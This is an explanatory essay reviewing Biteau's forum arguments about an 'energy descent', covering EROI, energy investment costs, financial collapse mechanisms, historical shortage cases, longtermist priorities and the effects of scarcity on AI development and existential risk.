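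Biteau's own example was Germany. He asked what its government would say if told that losing Russian gas, about a tenth of its energy, would cost less than 1% of GDP. Russia stopped piping gas to Germany around the time he wrote. The German economy still grew in 2022 and shrank by less than 1% in 2023. But Germany could buy gas elsewhere, which would be harder in a worldwide shortage.

### How much can the world invest in energy?

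Biteau uses the same rule to argue that high prices cannot pay for a new energy system. He cites an estimate from the research firm BloombergNEF that the transition could require as much as $173 trillion over three decades, and compares these 30 years of spending with a single year of world GDP, $87 trillion in 2019. Averaged over the 30 years, the investment is $5.8 trillion a year, or 6.6% of 2019 GDP, and some of it would replace money that companies would have spent on oilfields anyway. Customers later repay the investment through their energy bills, so a total that included both the investment and the bills would count it twice.

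He also mentions that Germany had spent about $400 billion on wind and solar power but reduced the share of fossil fuels in its primary energy only from 84% to 78%. Germany spent much of that money on solar panels when they were far more expensive than they are now.

Biteau makes a better argument when he sets money aside. Governments can print money, but the transition needs workers, steel and energy that people would otherwise use for something else. Parrique argues similarly that a motorway and a cycle path compete for the same materials, however much money a country has. Robin answered that a solar panel is an energy loan, because it returns more energy than it took to make.

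Solar panels take energy to make before they produce any, but so far the amount is small. A panel that lasts 20 years and has an EROI of 10 generates the energy used to make it in two years. Solar output grew by about 2.3 exajoules in 2025, so making the new panels would have taken roughly 4.6 exajoules, less than 1% of the world's energy. That alone would not leave the rest of the economy short of energy, though grids, batteries and electric trucks need energy too.

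If private investment fell short, Robin expected governments to step in, as they do in wartime. Biteau thought that governments would probably step in only after a serious economic crisis, and that a war economy needs an enemy.

### What a low EROI would cost

Biteau originally wrote that if solar panels had an EROI of 2, half of society's resources would go into producing energy. In October 2022 timunderwood called this a mistake. An EROI of 2 means society has to build twice as many panels as it would if they took no energy to make. Whether it can afford that depends on what a panel costs.

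To show this, timunderwood imagined a world that ran entirely on solar power with an EROI of 2. It would need about 150,000 gigawatts of panels. If the panels lasted 20 years and world GDP were $100 trillion, the share of GDP spent on them would depend on their price.

| Cost per watt, installed | Yearly cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $1.5 trillion | 1.5% |
| $1 | $7.5 trillion | 7.5% |
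| $5 | $37.5 trillion | 37.5% |
| $100 | $750 trillion | 750% |

At the time, large solar farms cost about $1 per watt. The table leaves out storage, new power lines and interest, and 5% interest alone would raise the $7.5 trillion to about $12 trillion. These omissions don't change the main point, because the same EROI can go with a trivial cost or an impossibly high one.

Biteau dropped the claim the next day and removed it from his companion document. A month later another commenter, vincentzh, defended it with a derivation. Let E be the energy that society produces. The number of panels it needs is E divided by the energy each panel produces, and the total cost is that number times the cost of a panel. Now assume that a panel's cost is proportional to the energy used to make it, at α dollars per unit of energy. The total cost is then αE/EROI. If GDP is also proportional to energy, at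 β dollars per unit, then:

energy's share of GDP = (α/β) / EROI

If α equals β, an EROI of 2 gives a share of one half, as Biteau had written. But the derivation assumes that energy determines the cost of a panel, which timunderwood had disputed. In the $1 case above, α is only about 15% of β, so making the panels would take nearly seven times as much energy per dollar as making the average product. That is a lot for a manufactured good, so panels with such a poor EROI would probably cost more than $1 per watt. The formula is a reasonable first guess, but the ratio α/β has to come from cost data.

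Measuring EROI in money doesn't avoid this problem. *The Decline of Global Energy Return on Energy Invested (EROI)* calculates it for 76 countries from input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another. Because such an EROI is calculated from spending, it will tend to move with the cost of energy, so a correlation between the two would not show that a low physical EROI makes energy expensive.

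Biteau still thought that energy with a lower EROI usually costs more. He put the EROI of Ghawar, the giant Saudi oilfield, at 50, and producers there had little to do except drill. Shale oil has an EROI of 5 to 10 and needs horizontal wells, chemicals and hundreds of trucks carrying water. When timunderwood imagined robots building solar panels in space, Biteau overstated the effect of a low EROI. He thought the robots would need 10,000 times as many panels at an EROI of 1.01 as at 100. The correct figure is about 100 times, because the share of energy left over falls from 99% to 1%.

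He also still held that a complex society needs a high EROI. He cited estimates that transport alone requires at least 3, once the energy for roads and trucks is included, and that most past societies had more than 10, even hunter-gatherers. Robin replied that the older figures mainly describe food production and reveal little about an economy that runs on solar power. Whether a source meets the threshold also depends on what counts as one source. Suppose a panel has an EROI of 10 and all its output goes into making more panels. Together they return 100 times the original energy, so a solar-powered panel factory would meet a threshold that a single panel does not. Biteau answered that this works only if the factory can keep finding workers, sites and materials. In July 2023 he wrote that the EROI of renewables "is indeed correct", apparently using "correct" in the French sense of "good enough".

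## Could contraction become collapse, and what would that mean for AI and longtermist plans?

Countries have lost a large part of their output without collapsing. Greece's economy shrank by about a quarter after 2008, and Ukraine's by more than half in the 1990s. Many people became much poorer, but both countries kept a working government and could still borrow from abroad. Biteau fears that a worldwide contraction would be harder to survive, because no country could easily help the others and investors would expect the decline to continue.

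### From expensive oil to failing banks

Biteau takes this mechanism from a German armed forces study of peak oil that was leaked to the press in 2010. The study describes a possible worst case, without giving its probability, in which oil production peaks and other fuels can't make up the loss for the foreseeable future.

1. Oil becomes expensive, so people buy less and output falls. Higher transport costs raise the price of all traded goods, and some people can no longer afford essential food.
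2. Governments collect less tax but have to spend more on food imports and the unemployed. They have less left for developing substitutes for oil.
3. Companies and investors realise that the economy will keep shrinking. Most companies stop making profits, so they can't repay their loans and nobody invests in them. Banks and stock exchanges may fail.
4. People lose confidence in money. Trade between countries breaks down, governments go bankrupt, and it becomes hard to produce and distribute enough food.

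In an ordinary recession, lenders help companies through because they expect a recovery. The German authors noted that unemployment in West Germany quadrupled in the mid-1970s even though everyone knew that the oil crisis would end.

A faster contraction does more harm to borrowers. Suppose a company earns 100 a year and pays 30 a year on its debts. If its income grows by 2% a year, the payments take 25% of it after ten years. If its income shrinks instead, they take 33% at a decline of 1% a year and 41% at 3%. Lenders who saw a slow decline coming could also lend less. The greater danger is that lenders all realise at once that borrowers can't repay.

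The authors' claim that most companies would make no profit is doubtful. People in a shrinking economy still buy bread and electricity, and companies can make money selling them. Japan's GDP in yen, not adjusted for inflation, was lower in 2012 than in 1997. Several of its banks failed in the late 1990s, but the financial system survived. Japan's real output did not shrink over that period, though, so this is only a partial test.

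Biteau describes the mechanism as a bank run. In the comments on *The great energy descent (short version)*, he wrote that debt doubles every 7–8 years while the economy takes 20–25, so lenders will eventually notice that they can't all get their money back. Robin answered that the world's ratio of debt to GDP had grown by only about 1% a year from 2000 to 2018. On Biteau's figures, the ratio would have roughly tripled in that time, but it rose by about a fifth. Biteau may have compared debt that includes inflation with GDP that excludes it. Robin added that regulators now make banks hold more capital and test whether they could survive a crisis. Biteau welcomed this but doubted that it would stop a run caused by a real shortage of energy and materials.

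### Cuba, North Korea and other cases

Cuba and North Korea both lost cheap oil when the Soviet Union collapsed. North Korea's energy imports fell by 75%. Coal mines flooded because there was too little electricity to run the pumps, and the coal shortage then cut the electricity supply further. Farms went without fertiliser and irrigation, the government was slow to adapt, and hundreds of thousands of people died in the famine that followed.

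When Cuba lost about half its oil, its economy shrank by about a third and people went hungry, but the government rationed food and kept schools and hospitals open. In *The great energy descent*, Biteau gives some of the credit to Cubans trained in organic farming, who taught other farmers to manage without chemicals. He admits that Cuba's warm climate helped and that the country still imports 60–80% of its food.

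Comparing only two countries can't separate the effects of policy from those of the weather. Both governments survived, so these are cases of severe hardship more than political collapse. The shock was also far more sudden than depletion would be. If the world's oil supply fell by 2% a year, it would take nearly 70 years to fall by 75%.

Biteau thinks rich countries could suffer more than Cuba did, because few of their people know how to farm and French cities get only about 2% of their food locally. But rich countries also have more to cut. About 41% of the world's cereals go to farmed animals. If a fertiliser shortage reduced the harvest by a fifth, halving the animals' share would make up for the loss, but rich meat-eaters can outbid poor people for grain.

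Robin asked for examples of societies that fell because they couldn't buy a resource. Biteau suggested Syria and Venezuela, but Robin replied that these countries had depended on selling oil, not buying it. That is a fair answer for those two, but Biteau had also mentioned Sri Lanka, which ran out of foreign currency in 2022 and couldn't pay for fuel. Protesters drove out the president, but the state survived and the economy was growing again by 2024. Cuba and North Korea also depended on imported oil. None of these three importers faced a world oil shortage, but such a shortage could leave many poor countries similarly unable to pay for fuel.

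Robin's own example was guano, the bird droppings that farmers used as fertiliser in the 19th century. As the deposits ran down, chemists learned to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. The example shows that people can overcome a shortage of a material. But the new process needed a lot of energy, so the example is less reassuring about a shortage of energy.

### Fuel stocks and rationing

Biteau thinks even a short break in the diesel supply could be disastrous. If a war or an embargo stopped the trucks, shops would run out of food within days or weeks, and waterworks would run out of chlorine.

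Robin answered that every European country had at least 61 days of fuel in stock, and that high prices would close factories long before they stopped food deliveries. If essential deliveries used a fifth of the diesel, a 61-day stock could supply them for about 300 days. Biteau also favours rationing and says it improved health in Britain during the Second World War.

Biteau replied that a long worldwide shortage was untested, because countries short of oil had always been able to buy it elsewhere. The 2026 war has since been a partial test. People got through seven months of reduced oil supply, which supports Robin's view of temporary disruptions but is much weaker evidence about a permanent decline.

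Biteau also cited a warning from Maximo Torero, chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, that expensive fertiliser could cut the next grain harvest by up to 40%. World cereal production fell by only one or two percent in 2022 and reached a record in 2023.

### Do longtermists ignore the danger?

Biteau is partly right that effective altruists treat an energy descent as too unlikely. They have written little about depletion as a cause of collapse, but their main works do not ignore it.

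In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that climate change has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, and he gives the same estimate for other environmental damage. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse with no recovery. Ord isn't estimating the chance of a long recession, so someone could expect decades of contraction and still agree with him.

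Ord also recommended research into whether "any kind of resource depletion currently poses an existential risk". 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, published the recommendation, and Biteau quotes it. Although it is one line in a long list rather than an investigation, it shows that a leading longtermist considered the question open.

William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, published in the same month as Biteau's posts, has a chapter on collapse. MacAskill thinks humanity would probably recover even if most people died. But he worries that the survivors would have too little easily accessible coal to industrialise again, and gives this as a reason to leave coal in the ground. Biteau makes almost the same point about recovery, but he thinks depletion itself could cause a collapse, while MacAskill is mainly concerned with collapses caused by war or disease.

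John Halstead's 2022 report on climate change and longtermism gave Biteau some evidence, as it reported that growth in renewables was accelerating in only 5 of the 27 countries sampled, stable in 11 and stalling in 11. Halstead still concluded that climate change was very unlikely to cause human extinction. Robin objected that the renewables figures covered only solar power and left out most of the 60 countries in the original study. Spain, which that study had classed as stalling, increased its solar output by almost 80% in the next two years.

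*Pausing AI vs degrowth in rich countries*, a 2023 forum post, repeats Biteau's complaint and recommends his series. It reports that a search of the forum gave 22 results for "degrowth" and 5,287 for "AI". This shows how little attention degrowth gets there, but not whether people have bad reasons for neglecting it. One critic replied that limits to growth exist but are too far away to matter, because solar power can supply plenty of energy and known mineral reserves have often grown. Another commenter would support degrowth policies if climate change had more than a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and only about 12 years remained, so their disagreement with the post is mostly about probabilities.

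Other longtermists might accept Biteau's forecast and still give it low priority, because they care most about harm that lasts. If civilisation could survive for a million years, a century of contraction would be 0.01% of that time. They would need to know how likely a collapse is to be permanent. If Biteau's 20% figure for the collapse of all nations is right, and 1 in 20 such collapses would be permanent, the existential risk would be 1%, ten times Ord's estimate for environmental damage other than climate change. Biteau doesn't estimate the chance of recovery, so his case to longtermists is incomplete. Effective altruists who focus on people alive today would have reason to care about mass hunger whatever the chance of recovery.

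Biteau's forum comments on moral progress come closer to a longtermist argument. He argues that machines made it easier to abolish slavery and helped women gain freedom by reducing housework. If he is right, an energy descent could reverse some of this progress, and the resulting values might outlast the shortage.

### What Biteau says about AI

Biteau's claims about AI depend on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In 2022 he wrote that if AGI was likely within ten years, an energy descent should not change much. If it took longer, financial crises could reduce investment and slow the growth of computing power. Companies with more urgent problems might drop research that didn't pay off quickly. Chips could also become scarce, because making them depends on long supply chains and even a one-minute blackout can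 interrupt weeks of work. He thought these problems would make AGI less likely if it had not appeared before the descent began. He also said he needed more input from experts.

His ten years end in 2032. So far AI has advanced very quickly while the energy supply has kept growing. AI systems now handle long programming tasks and solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Companies kept investing heavily in AI through the energy shocks of 2022 and 2026. An energy descent that began in the 2030s might therefore come too late to prevent AGI.

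Biteau was right that AI uses a small share of the world's energy. The IEA estimated that all data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 0.3% of final energy. The share is higher in the United States, where the environmental writer Bill McKibben, in *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, quotes roughly 4.4% of electricity. AI companies can usually pay more for power than most other users, so a modest worldwide decline in energy supply would probably not stop them, although a lack of grid connections can delay a particular data centre.

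Robin thought a fixed energy supply would limit AI only weakly, because the energy needed for a given amount of computing had halved every few years. If it halved every three years, the same electricity would support ten times as much computing after a decade. Even if the electricity available to AI fell by 1% a year, computing would grow ninefold. Robin also saw a danger that AI could raise energy demand so fast that new renewables would add to fossil fuels instead of replacing them.

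Biteau's concerns about money and chips are more serious. AI developers need enormous investment long before they know what it will earn, so a financial crisis could slow them even if electricity stayed cheap. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and imports over 95% of its energy. But a blockade or an earthquake could also interrupt chip production, so this weakness is not specific to an energy descent.

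### Would less energy make humanity safer?

Biteau thinks a decline in energy might make extinction less likely, because people would have less power to destroy themselves. In *The great energy descent*, he cites Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of extinction, but that figure covers all existential catastrophes this century, not only extinction. The largest part of it is a 1 in 10 risk from AI, so much of the benefit would depend on whether energy declined early enough to prevent dangerous AI.

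It would do less about nuclear weapons. The United States built the first ones in 1945, when the world used less than a fifth of the energy it uses now. If energy use fell by 1% a year, it would take about 160 years to reach a fifth of today's level. Biteau also expects scarcity to cause wars over resources and to help authoritarian leaders, which could make nuclear war more likely.

The effect on climate change is more favourable, because people would burn less fossil fuel. Biteau cites a 2016 study that accounted for limits on fossil fuel reserves and gave a 15% chance of 5°C of warming by 2100. He expects a rapid energy descent to make that much less likely, though the study still gave a 63% chance of 3°C.

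A longer dangerous period could also cancel out a lower yearly risk. Ord's 1 in 6 risk over a century is about 0.18% a year. If an energy descent halved the yearly risk, but people took 500 years instead of 100 to develop good protection against these dangers, the total risk would rise from 17% to about 37%. Biteau doesn't assume such a delay, but he would need to rule it out before concluding that less energy makes humanity safer.

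Biteau has kept this view even as he has become more optimistic about renewables. In a comment from late 2022 or later, he wrote that continued energy growth "isn't necessarily good news", because it increases people's ability to damage the environment and create existential risks. He writes in his forum profile that longtermism could be important but that humanity will probably hit energy limits before an extinction event. He also doubts that the future of industrial civilisation will be good overall, since factory farming might keep expanding, so he is less worried than most longtermists about losing that future.

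### Space

Biteau argues that settling other stars would take centuries of growth and new inventions. Chemical rockets are already close to their maximum speed, so a starship would need something like fusion or antimatter. He doubts that a society short of energy would pay for a decades-long journey with an uncertain result. He also thinks mining in space would take too much energy, because asteroids lack the geological processes that concentrate ore on Earth.

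These are good reasons to expect no interstellar travel soon, but they don't justify his 99% confidence that it will never happen. A civilisation that recovered after 500 years could try again. Some asteroids are mostly metal, so the lack of ordinary ores does not rule out mining them. Denkenberger expects expansion into space within the next few centuries.

Biteau suggests that energy limits might explain why astronomers have seen no sign of other civilisations. This explanation would work only if nearly every civilisation failed to overcome those limits. The lack of signs is equally compatible with intelligent life being extremely rare.

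### What Biteau would fund

Biteau's priority is keeping people fed with little fuel. He recommends ALLFED's research on emergency foods, such as seaweed and protein from leaves, and its plans to give people grain now fed to animals. Denkenberger has also studied using solar power to make fertiliser on farms. Biteau wants more farmers to learn methods that need less fuel and fertiliser, and more people to eat plant-based diets.

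He also recommends local stocks of essentials, such as chlorine for drinking water, and rationing plans that governments prepare before a crisis. He suggests simple tools that people can repair without long supply chains, shortwave radio to spread instructions in an emergency, and help for people distressed by the prospect of decline. He would like local communities to develop political and economic institutions that could work with less trade. In *The great energy descent (short version)*, he proposes a forecasting tournament to estimate the chance of an energy descent. He has no cost-effectiveness estimates for these ideas.

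Biteau would spend only a limited amount on new sources of energy. He says companies and governments already work on them, and new sources would probably delay the decline by only a few decades while factory farming and environmental damage continued. This is hard to reconcile with his fear of famine. If a shortage of energy could starve people, a few more decades of supply would give farmers and truck makers the time he says they lack.

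His other recommendations vary in how much they depend on his forecast. Emergency food and rationing plans would also help after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, so they could be worth funding even if an energy descent is unlikely. Moving many people back into farming would be an expensive mistake if energy stayed plentiful.
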